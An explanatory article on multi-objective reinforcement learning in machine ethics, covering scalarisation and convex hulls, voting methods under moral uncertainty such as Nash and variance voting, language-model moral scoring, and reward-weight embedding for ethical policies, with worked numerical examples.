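# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for machine ethics and moral uncertainty

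## Several rewards instead of one, and the moral questions put to them

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent (a program or robot that acts in some environment) learns from several reward signals rather than the single signal used in ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically, adopted it because it lets them separate moral considerations from the agent's everyday task and from one another. Some give each moral theory its own reward. Others use one reward for the task and another for each moral value, or infer the moral rewards from how people behave.

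### From a single reward to a vector

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts in some *state*, such as the position of a truck and the load it carries. It takes an *action*, receives a number called a *reward*, and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. It may be deterministic or give probabilities over the actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one episode, which is one run from start to finish. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. The agent looks by trial and error for the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over many episodes. The set-up is called a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the current state and action.

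A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs in one component. Each action now earns a vector of rewards, one number per objective, and the worth of a policy π becomes a vector too. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define this *value vector* as

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\,\big]$$

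where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector earned on step *t*, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over episodes in which the agent follows π. Single numbers always put two policies in order, or tie them. Vectors may not, because one policy can do better on the first objective and worse on the second. What remains is a weaker comparison. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other policy dominates it, so that any gain on one objective would cost something on another.

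The simplest way to combine the objectives into a single number is *linear scalarisation*, which multiplies each objective by a positive weight and adds up the results. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise the sum. A very small example shows the drawback of this method.

Suppose a truck carries medicine to two villages, with a reward of (1, 0) for each delivery to the first and (0, 1) for each delivery to the second. Ignore discounting and chance. Policy A serves only the first village and has value (10, 0). Policy B serves only the second and has value (0, 10). Policy C serves both but spends much of the day driving between them, so its value is (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal among themselves. Neither A nor B dominates C, because A is worse for the second village and B is worse for the first.

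Yet C is never the best policy under positive linear weights. If the first village has weight *w* and the second has weight 1 − *w*, policy A scores 10*w*, policy B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C always scores 4. The higher of A's and B's scores is always at least 5. As *w* rises past one half, the best policy changes from B directly to A, skipping the compromise C. If C were worth (6, 6), it would be the best policy under equal weights.

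The *convex hull* is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of linear weights. Here it contains A and B but not C. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) gives an equivalent test, in which a policy belongs to the hull if no mixture of other policies Pareto-dominates it. C fails this test because choosing between A and B with a fair coin toss before each episode gives an average of (5, 5), which beats C's (4, 4) on both objectives.

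The coin toss beats C only on average. In every episode it sends all the medicine to one village, and the other village would have been better off under C. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two criteria that give different answers here. One averages the results over episodes and then scores that average, while the other scores each episode and then averages the scores. If the score is the number of deliveries to the worse-served village, the coin toss gets 5 and C gets 4 on the first criterion, but on the second the coin toss gets 0 and C still gets 4. The two criteria always agree when the weights are linear, which is one reason the distinction is easy to overlook. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give a commercial example, a delivery firm with two large clients. Random alternation treats the clients equally in the long run, but a client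 who gets nothing in a given run may well end the contract. Hayes and colleagues also remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of drug.

A worst-served rule does select C, but it is harder to learn with. It returns 0 for every individual delivery, because each delivery reaches only one village, so it makes sense only when applied to accumulated totals. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, state this restriction for non-linear utility functions in general. The standard learning equations split a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and that split no longer works for non-linear functions evaluated episode by episode.

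Not everyone accepts that the vector is needed. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that reward maximisation is enough to account for all intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) disputes the assumption that such a reward can be a single number. Hayes and colleagues object to single rewards for more practical reasons. An engineer who writes a single reward function usually guesses at numbers, trains the agent, checks the result and guesses again, and so decides trade-offs that belong to somebody else, such as a government or a patient. The agent's decisions are also hard to question afterwards. If a robot with a single reward smashes a vase, it can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family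 dog by half a percentage point, which gives its owner a specific trade-off to disagree with.

### Moral theories as objectives

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) also begins with smashed vases and endangered pets, as examples of the many unacceptable ways a robotic vacuum cleaner can clean a room. Machine ethics had long used other tools for such cases. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), logic-based methods dominated the field, and many projects tried to turn a particular ethical theory into something a machine could apply. Utilitarianism and deontology come up very often. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that brings about the most well-being, counting everybody. Deontology holds that actions are right or wrong according to rules or duties, so a lie or a killing can be wrong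 even when its results are good.

A designer who had to pick one of these would be settling by decree a question that philosophers have not settled. *Moral uncertainty* is the condition of being unsure which moral theory is correct and having to act all the same. The usual formal treatment has two ingredients. A *credence* is the probability that someone gives to a theory, and the credences sum to one. *Choice-worthiness* is how good an action is according to one theory; in reinforcement learning it plays the part of that theory's reward. The best-known rule then tells the agent to maximise expected choice-worthiness:

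$$EC(a) = \sum_i C_i \, W_i(a)$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory *i* and $W_i(a)$ is the choice-worthiness of action *a* under it.

Suppose a lie that would spare someone distress scores +5 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, while telling the truth scores 0 under both. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the lie's expected score is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. The agent should therefore tell the truth, even though the theory it finds more probable favours the lie. If its credence in utilitarianism were above two thirds, it should lie. This calculation assumes that a point is worth the same under both theories, which is doubtful.

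The formula is linear scalarisation with credences as weights, so it behaves as it did in the truck example. If A, B and C were courses of action, and the two numbers were their choice-worthiness under two moral theories, no credences would make the formula choose C, even if C were tolerable under both theories. Whether this is a defect depends on what the objectives are. Hayes and colleagues point out that linear weights can be read as a belief about which objective is the "true" one, but that ordinary multi-objective problems have no true objective. Someone who thinks that one moral theory is correct, but doesn't know which, does believe in a true objective. For that person, passing over C is reasonable enough, because another option always has higher expected choice-worthiness. But for someone who thinks that welfare and duty both matter, never choosing C looks like a mistake in the method.

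### Three early proposals

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, took the first view. They assumed a single true ethical utility function and treated it as a hidden part of the state. This makes the decision process partially observable, so an agent that solves it weighs both what an action achieves and what it would reveal about the hidden state.

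Abel and colleagues took their first test case, Cake or Death, from Stuart Armstrong. An agent assigns equal probability to two hypotheses: that baking people cakes is ethical, and that killing them is. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if the first hypothesis is true, or kill three people, worth 3 if the second is. The wrong choice is worth 0. Baking at once has an expected value of 0.5 and killing at once 1.5, so an agent forced to act on its current beliefs would kill. If it can first ask a companion which hypothesis is true, without any penalty, asking is the best policy, with an expected value of 2. Armstrong's agent maximised a probability-weighted sum of the candidate utility functions, which has the same form as expected choice-worthiness. Because that sum changes as the agent learns, such an agent can have a motive to avoid learning. Abel and colleagues' version removes this motive by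 keeping the objective fixed and changing only the agent's beliefs.

In the second case, a robot must fetch an object from a burning room without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. It can take a short route through the fire or a long one around it, and it can ask the owner, which reduces its reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first, but by their published values this is right only if the robot is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the owner prefers the object. The long route is worth 5.7 either way, while asking yields, before any discounting, 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object. At even odds, the robot should therefore take the long route without asking. The approach has larger difficulties: somebody has to write down the candidate utility functions, one answer from a real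 person does not resolve all doubt, and exact solutions to partially observable problems are computationally feasible only for small cases.

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, came closer to the second view. They found that ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. They concluded that an aligned agent should keep those factors as separate utilities and choose among actions with a non-linear rule, which can select a policy like C. They proposed this form for a solution but did not specify what the objectives should be.

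Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues built a working system in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), which they presented in 2019 as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. Their agent plays the video game Pac-Man under a norm against eating ghosts, although eating one earns 200 points. The agent isn't told the norm. It learns one policy from the game's points and another by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. An orchestrator decides which policy to follow at each step. The orchestrator trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards, and the user chooses the weight λ given to the norm.

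Alone, the points policy averaged about 1,676 points a game, while the norm policy averaged about 1,269 and ate 0.03 ghosts. Combined, they behaved rather like the truck. The agent ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none with λ above 0.22. For moderate values of λ, the orchestrator sensibly followed the points policy until Pac-Man swallowed a capsule that makes ghosts edible, then followed the norm policy until the effect wore off. An observer can see at any moment which policy the agent is following, which was the main reason for combining policies instead of rewards.

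The experiment is weak evidence about ethics because the system only recovered a rule the researchers already knew. The demonstrations came from a program they had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, with 3 per cent random moves added to imitate human error. They left open whether an agent could also learn λ from demonstrations.

### How common the approach became

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews papers published before 4 January 2024 and lists 13 under multi-objective reinforcement learning, 14 under ordinary single-reward methods and 7 under inverse reinforcement learning, with some overlap. The review gives its total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another, so each method's share is hard to state. Four of the 13 multi-objective papers come from Manel Rodriguez-Soto's team. The multi-objective approach was therefore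 one of the two most common at the start of 2024, but the field was small. Deschamps and colleagues, who surveyed it that year with a focus on multi-objective methods, called the literature "still very limited". Vamplew and colleagues estimated in 2024 that most multi-objective work handled only two to four objectives, while a standard psychological inventory of basic human values has ten.

Vishwanath and colleagues also looked for who had decided what counted as ethical in each system, and found that most papers did not state this. The omission is easy to make with a single reward, because the moral judgement is combined with everything else in one number. With separate rewards, every method has to specify where the moral rewards come from and who or what sets the trade-off between them.

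## Ecoffet and Lehman: moral theories that vote on each action

Maximising expected choice-worthiness makes sense only if the theories' scores are in the same units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* starts from the difficulty of finding such units. Its test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people, and the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will hit one person instead. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so it scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at −X. Deontology, in this simplified form, counts only the harm that the agent causes, so it scores switching at −1 and doing nothing at 0. With equal credence in each theory, the agent should switch whenever X is greater than 2.

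Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, but the agent should then switch only if X is greater than 11. No fact about deontology determines whether −1 or −10 is the right score, because its unit is something like the degree to which the agent caused a harm, while utilitarianism's unit is a person harmed. The theories may be *incomparable*, meaning that they have no common scale.

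Ecoffet and Lehman first use expected choice-worthiness to merge any theories that share a scale. For the rest, they adopt a principle of *proportional say*, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its choice-worthiness values. They therefore treat the theories as voters and build two voting systems.

### Nash voting

In Nash voting, each theory has its own neural network, which learns how to vote. An episode runs as follows.

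1. Every theory starts with the same budget of votes.
2. At each step, each network receives the state, the credences and its remaining budget. It gives every action a number, positive for a vote in favour and negative for a vote against.
3. If a theory's votes cost more than it has left, the program shrinks them to fit.
4. The program multiplies the votes by the credences, adds them up and carries out the action with the highest total.
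5. It deducts the cost of the votes, which is the sum of their absolute sizes, from each budget.

Each network's reward is the choice-worthiness its own theory assigns to what happens. The networks are trained toward a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could increase its reward by changing only its own votes.

If an episode contains only one decision, a theory has no reason to save votes. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.55 and puts its whole budget on switching. Deontology, with a credence of 0.45, can vote for doing nothing, against switching, or some of each, but it always loses by 0.10. The theory with the higher credence therefore wins, however little it has at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "stakes insensitivity".

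### Variance voting

Variance voting prevents such tactics by calculating the votes directly from each theory's preferences. These take the form of Q-values. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total choice-worthiness that theory *i* can expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and afterwards follows the policy that the vote produces. With *k* actions available, the program works out

$$\mu_i(s)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_a Q_i(s,a), \qquad \sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

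and then picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

In words, it takes each theory's Q-values and subtracts their average in the current state. It then divides by the square root of their average variance across the states the agent meets, and weights the result by credence. A tiny constant added to the variance avoids division by zero. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies $\sigma_i$ by 10, so the vote doesn't change.

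The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill had already argued for normalising by variance in one-off decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman extended the idea to sequences of decisions and derived it from Nash voting. The derivation assumes that a theory votes with its true preferences, shifted and stretched however it chooses, that each vote uses up its square from the theory's budget, and that the sequence of states is fixed. Under these assumptions, the formula gives the strongest votes a theory can cast within its budget.

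### A worked decision

The double trolley problem adds a third option. The agent can push a large man onto the track, which stops the trolley but harms him. The side track now holds two people. Deontology scores pushing at −4, much worse than switching, because many deontologists think it worse to use a person as a means than to harm someone as a side effect. With X = 10, equal credences and the variance of this one decision, the votes are:

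| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

The utilitarian scores have a mean of −4.33 and a standard deviation of 4.03. Pushing scores 3.33 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it a vote of 0.83. Switching wins although neither theory ranks it first, and it would win for any utilitarian credence between about 0.23 and 0.88. Nash voting never selects switching. It selects pushing the man if utilitarianism has the higher credence and doing nothing if deontology does.

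Switching also has the highest expected choice-worthiness here, at −1.5, compared with −2.5 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing. But if deontology's scores are 10 times as large, doing nothing has the highest expected choice-worthiness, while variance voting still selects switching.

Once the variances have settled, variance voting is linear scalarisation with weights $C_i/\sigma_i$, so it can never choose an option outside the convex hull. If X is 2.2, for example, switching is still a Pareto-optimal compromise, but no credences would make it win. Switching can win only when X exceeds about 2.33.

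The votes respond to stakes because the normalisation averages over states. In a choice between two options, normalising each decision separately would always give a theory's preferred option a vote of +1 and the other −1, whether X was 2 or 10. An agent that faces many values of X instead divides by one typical spread, so utilitarianism's vote is stronger when X is large. If the original two-option problem is treated as a single choice, with X distributed uniformly between 1 and 10, the agent switches once X passes about 6.2 at equal credences, or about 3.2 with a utilitarian credence of 0.7.

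### Learning the Q-values

Ordinary Q-learning can't supply each theory's Q-values because it assumes that the next action will be the best one by that theory's standard. But the next action depends on a vote, which the theory may lose. Researchers call this mistaken assumption the *illusion of control*.

Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate this problem with a guard who protects the large man, so that the agent must lie to the guard before it can push him. Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie, and deontology mildly opposes it. Suppose there are five people on the track (X = 5) and deontology has enough credence to block the push. Under Q-learning, utilitarianism values lying at −1, as though the push were certain to follow, and votes heavily for it. The agent lies, but deontology wins the next vote and the trolley hits the five people. This outcome is worse than doing nothing under deontology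 and no better under utilitarianism.

The remedy is a learning target from an algorithm called SARSA:

$$y_i = W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

where *a′* is the action that the agent really takes next. Lying without pushing is then worth −5 to utilitarianism, the same as not lying, and the reason to vote for it disappears. In the experiment the agent trained by Q-learning often lied without pushing. The agent trained by this method, Variance-SARSA, did so only in rare cases that Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to unstable training.

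Variance-SARSA converges if the variances converge, but they don't always. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case in which two equally credible theories disagree about the first step. Whichever theory wins, the agent moves to a state where that theory's Q-values vary more. This raises the winner's variance and shrinks its votes, so the decision flips, and the cycle repeats forever. A policy that chose randomly between the two steps would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outlined an algorithm that might learn such a policy, but did not test it.

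### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman built four small gridworlds: the original trolley problem, the double version, the version with the guard and a "doomsday" version. They trained each variant once, for 10 million steps, varying the credences and drawing X between 1 and 10. They then ran the trained agent on every combination of 300 credence settings and 300 values of X, and plotted where its decision changed.

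In the original problem, variance voting responded to stakes, but Nash voting ignored them. Nash voting improved when each episode contained two trolley problems and the theories had a single budget for both. The networks learned to save votes when X was low in the first problem, since the second might matter more. In the double problem, variance voting chose the compromise over a wide range of credences, while Nash voting didn't, apart from minor artefacts. Nash voting did sometimes compromise when neither network knew during training which theory it was competing against. This suggests that Nash voting fails to compromise partly because the networks know enough about their opponents to vote tactically.

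The evidence is thin, with one run per variant and almost no tuning. Several Nash voting runs never stabilized. For unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman published the plot they judged most representative of the equilibrium, rather than the last one.

In *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues (2025) reused the code and added a third theory, justice, which penalises harm to people crossing the road legally. They also added scenes with a jaywalker and an animal on the side track. They too concluded that variance voting outperforms Nash voting, which remained insensitive to stakes. The researchers again chose the scores themselves. For example, pushing the large man loses 2 points under justice and 4 under deontology.

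Variance voting does badly on the doomsday problem, which gives the agent an extra action that harms a great many people. Utilitarianism scores this action at −300 and deontology scores it at −10. Neither theory favours the action and the agent never takes it, but its presence causes the agent to do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise switch.

Dividing by $\sigma_i$ causes this. If the problem is again treated as a single choice, with X averaged over 1 to 10, adding doomsday makes utilitarianism's typical spread about 54 times as large and deontology's only 9 times as large. At X = 10, the gap between the utilitarian votes for switching and for doing nothing falls from 3.46 to 0.06. Deontology's gap, which favours doing nothing, falls from 2 to 0.22, so deontology now prevails at equal credences. Deleting doomsday before the vote would work here, but a third theory that favoured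 doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring that option back.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no deterministic voting system for three or more options can have all three of the following properties. Pareto efficiency means that if every voter prefers A to B, the system doesn't choose B. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option that doesn't win doesn't change the outcome. Non-dictatorship means that no single voter decides the result. A dictatorship can't give voters a proportional say, so a designer has to give up either Pareto efficiency or independence of irrelevant alternatives.

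Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting is Pareto efficient once its Q-values and variances have settled. If every theory scores action A at least as high as action B, and at least one scores A higher, then A also has the higher weighted sum. The doomsday problem shows that variance voting lacks independence. They only conjecture that Nash voting has independence, because adding doomsday did not change the Nash voting agent's decisions, and that it is not Pareto efficient, because Nash equilibria in general can be bad for everyone.

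A lottery escapes the theorem but has its own problems. The best-known version picks one theory at random, with its credence as the probability, and takes the action that theory ranks highest. An option that scores 99 out of 100 under both theories then loses to options that score 100 under one and 0 under the other. An agent that drew lots at every step would also eventually act on a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent, even if that theory favoured shutting down the internet for good.

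### Objections

If a theory's credence determined the size of its voting budget, splitting the theory in two could change the outcome. Suppose deontology has a credence of 0.4, utilitarianism has 0.6, and casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget. Deontology could cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism would win. But if deontology were divided into two versions that agree about the case at hand, with a credence of 0.2 each, together they could cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by its credence, so the two versions together have the same weight as the original theory.

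Some theories only rank options, so there are no scores to normalise. For these, MacAskill proposes using the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by its position in the ranking. Other theories may be lexicographic, meaning that one consideration always takes priority over another. Ecoffet and Lehman leave these to future work.

The method takes the credences as given, either from the designer or from a survey. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus show one way to use survey data, with a statistical model that sorts people into hidden groups by their choices. Designers can also change the credences after training, because the networks take them as an input and train on many different values.

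*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) lets a theory's credence differ between actions. Its example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in one room or scarce insulin in another. Utilitarianism favours the insulin, but only if the blockade lasts, which a small robot with little time can't predict well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply each theory's credence by a reliability factor for each action and rescale the results. With a factor of 0.1 for the insulin room, utilitarianism's credence falls from 0.6 to 0.13 for that room and stays at 0.6 for the patient's.

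They prove that such adjustments can violate even the Pareto principle. In their example, the insulin room scores 1 and the patient's room 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under another, so both theories rank the insulin room higher. But if the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's, the totals are 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil see this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total, and they don't think it is necessarily a fault. The reversal depends, though, on where each theory's zero is set, which is another form of the scale problem. If 3 is subtracted from both of the second theory's scores, its ranking stays the same, but the totals become 1 for the insulin room and 0 for the patient's.

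Ecoffet and Lehman doubt their method's assumption that moral theories share no common scale. People seem able to weigh duties against consequences, so a common scale may exist but be hard to find. They suggest asking experts for scores directly, or inferring a scale from what people say the agent should do. If either worked, expected choice-worthiness would be usable again and voting would be unnecessary.

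### Other ways to combine theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) adapts *hypothetical retrospection* instead of using credences and votes. In this procedure, which comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes.

Their main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for a delivery, he survives with probability 0.16. If he steals, both survive with probability 0.6, one of them dies with probability 0.3 and both die with probability 0.1. One theory counts deaths and the other forbids stealing. For every policy and outcome, the program constructs an argument that the policy was right. Another policy's argument defeats it if, by some theory, that policy's outcome was better and the policy could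 also have been expected to do better. The program picks the policy with the lowest probability of ending in a defeated argument, which here is waiting. The probability is 0.84 for waiting, because Hal's death counts against it, and 1 for stealing, because every outcome involves a theft.

In a more detailed version, where the delivery was 200 minutes away, the program had Hal steal even when one of the theories opposed stealing. When a theory allowed theft with compensation, Hal left as much money as he could.

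Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 changes nothing here either, because each theory's scores are compared only with each other. This is a cruder way to express uncertainty, though, because a designer can rank one theory above another or treat them as equals but can't give them credences of 60 and 40 per cent.

All these rules rest on philosophers' and engineers' ideas of a fair compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) instead asked members of the public to choose among three health proposals that benefited three groups unequally. They focused on cases in which adding the benefits favours one proposal and multiplying them favours another. Without visual aids, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, at least 145 of 216 matched the product.

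The product rule, known as the Nash Product, comes from John Nash's work on bargaining and is unrelated to Nash voting. It is attractive for moral uncertainty partly because multiplying one party's scores by 10 multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. It can also choose compromises outside the convex hull, which no linear weights select. In the earlier example of the medicine truck, adding 1 to every score to avoid zeros gives products of 11 for serving either village alone and 25 for serving both, so the rule chooses the compromise. However, like the robot's credences, the rule needs a meaningful zero. Moore and colleagues also tested only Americans, and only on sharing benefits among groups, so people might judge differently between moral theories. In the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars, the two rules differed in only 0.7 per cent of cases.

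### Moral scores from language models

In the trolley experiments, the researchers wrote every score by hand. Outside a gridworld, a system has to detect when a harm or a lie occurs, and recent work uses language models for this. *MoralReason* (2025) trains models to apply utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics to unfamiliar cases, using 680 ambiguous scenarios, but it doesn't combine the theories.

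Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, do combine them. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent on its ordinary task. AMULED then describes each situation in words to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which answers five times, each time as a follower of a different kind of ethics: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. Each answer gives the actions probabilities that sum to 1. AMULED merges the five answers into one reward and retrains the agent, with a penalty for moving too far from its original policy.

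The merging method comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. This is reasonable for sensors, since one that disagrees with the rest is probably faulty, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may still be right. Under proportional say, that theory would keep its full weight. A fixed total of 1 also doesn't guarantee that a theory with a great deal at stake has more influence than one with little.

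Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two simple tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies by passing them, but avoid sleeping ones. A handwritten reward worked best on this task. The language model sometimes sent the robot over a sleeping baby it had already identified, although another route was just as short. The larger GPT-4o reasoned better about a similar prompt. In the second task, a car should rescue grandmothers without hitting other traffic. The handwritten reward led to many rescues but also many collisions, and AMULED balanced the two goals better. It also met most of the ethical goals better than majority voting or averaging. The "human" feedback it outperformed came from programs following fixed rules, and Dubey and colleagues left comparison with real people's judgements to later studies.

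In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues point to the further risk that language models tend to be overconfident about moral dilemmas, while people are often very uncertain. In a system like AMULED, an overconfident model could represent a theory as strongly favouring one action when the theory's own supporters would hesitate.

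## Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues: reward weights that make the ethical policy the best one

In the Pac-Man experiment, the researchers tried one weight after another and found that the agent stopped eating ghosts once the weight on the norm passed about 0.22. Manel Rodriguez-Soto's team calculates such a threshold before training starts. A designer specifies what the agent ought to do, and an algorithm works out how much the moral rewards must count for an ordinary reward-maximising agent to do it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) presented the idea to address the lack of theoretical guarantees in earlier work.

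In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) divide value alignment into two steps. *Reward specification* turns a moral value, such as civility, into rewards. *Ethical embedding* combines those rewards with the reward for the agent's everyday goal. They leave the choice of moral theory to others and focus on how to build a chosen value into an agent. They also choose not to learn the moral rewards from observed behaviour alone, because people's habits may not be ethical and some norms, such as a ban on stealing, have to hold without exception.

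### From a moral value to rewards

This method defines a moral value as a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or requires an action, and a function that scores actions from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). The function accounts for acts like charity, which a list of duties would leave out because they are good but not obligatory.

The agent loses 1 point for each norm it violates, by doing something forbidden or failing to do something required. It gains the score of any praiseworthy action. An action that is blameworthy but permitted earns 0, because the designers did not want to restrict the agent further. The ethical reward is the sum of the penalties $R_N$ and the praise $R_E$.

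A policy counts as *ethical* if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. An agent that obeys every norm but passes up a chance to be charitable is therefore not ethical, so the definition in effect requires acts that were introduced as going beyond duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition seems too restrictive, but argue that it is necessary for the guarantee.

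### The smallest sufficient weight

Several policies may be ethical, and some of them will serve the agent's own goal better than others. The best of them for that goal is called *ethical-optimal*. Ethical embedding looks for a weight $w_e$ such that every policy that maximises

$$R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is ethical-optimal, where $R_0$ is the reward for the agent's own goal. Some such weight always exists if the environment is finite and an ethical policy is possible. An unethical policy may earn more individual reward, but that advantage is fixed, while its ethical shortfall costs more and more as $w_e$ rises. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight defeats every unethical one.

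The team wants the smallest such weight to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original. The algorithm finds this weight as follows.

1. It computes the convex hull with an existing method, Convex Hull Value Iteration.
2. It picks out the two hull policies with the highest ethical values.
3. It calculates the weight at which the more ethical of the two overtakes the other.

Two policies are enough because the best policy moves along the hull towards higher ethical value as the weight rises, and the last change is always from the second most ethical policy to the most ethical one.

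### The public civility game

The test case is a small grid on which an agent travels to work and finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but hurts another agent if that agent is standing there, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The other agent follows a fixed route, with a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start. The individual reward is +20 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other step. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. The discount factor is 0.7.

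The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Best when $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm, no more | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

An ethical value of 0.24 is what 1 point is worth after four steps of discounting (0.7⁴). The regimented policy gets half of that, which fits an agent that uses the bin only when throwing the rubbish would hit somebody. To make the ethical policy the best one, the weight must exceed

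$$\frac{1.43-0.59}{0.24-0.12} = 7.$$

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose an ethical weight of 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, which learned to take the rubbish to the bin. Its results settled at the ethical policy's values in fewer than 1,500 episodes. In describing this run, they mistakenly give the weight as 0.71 instead of 7.1 and the ethical value as 2.4 instead of 0.24. With a weight of 0.71, the unethical policy would score 4.3 and the ethical policy only 0.8.

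### Several values in order of rank

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a 2023 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the method from a single value to a ranked list of values, each with its own reward. The list includes the agent's own goal as the value of "achievement", which must not be ranked first. The ethical policy is the one that is best in *lexicographic order*, meaning that it does as well as possible on the top value, and lower values count only to break ties.

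Suppose an agent has four actions, with rewards of (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2) on three values. The third value ranks highest, then the first, then the second. Two actions tie at 8 on the third value, and the first value breaks the tie in favor of (4, 3, 8). Weights of (10, 1, 100) reproduce this choice, with a total of 843 against 808 for the runner-up. The smaller weights (3, 1, 4) also work, as do equal weights of 1, which give the four actions totals of 8, 7, 15 and 10.

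Linear weights can reproduce a strict ranking, even though they could not select the compromise in the medicine truck example, because the best policy under a lexicographic order is never such a compromise. If the first village ranked higher, the best policy would be the one that serves only that village, and that policy is on the hull.

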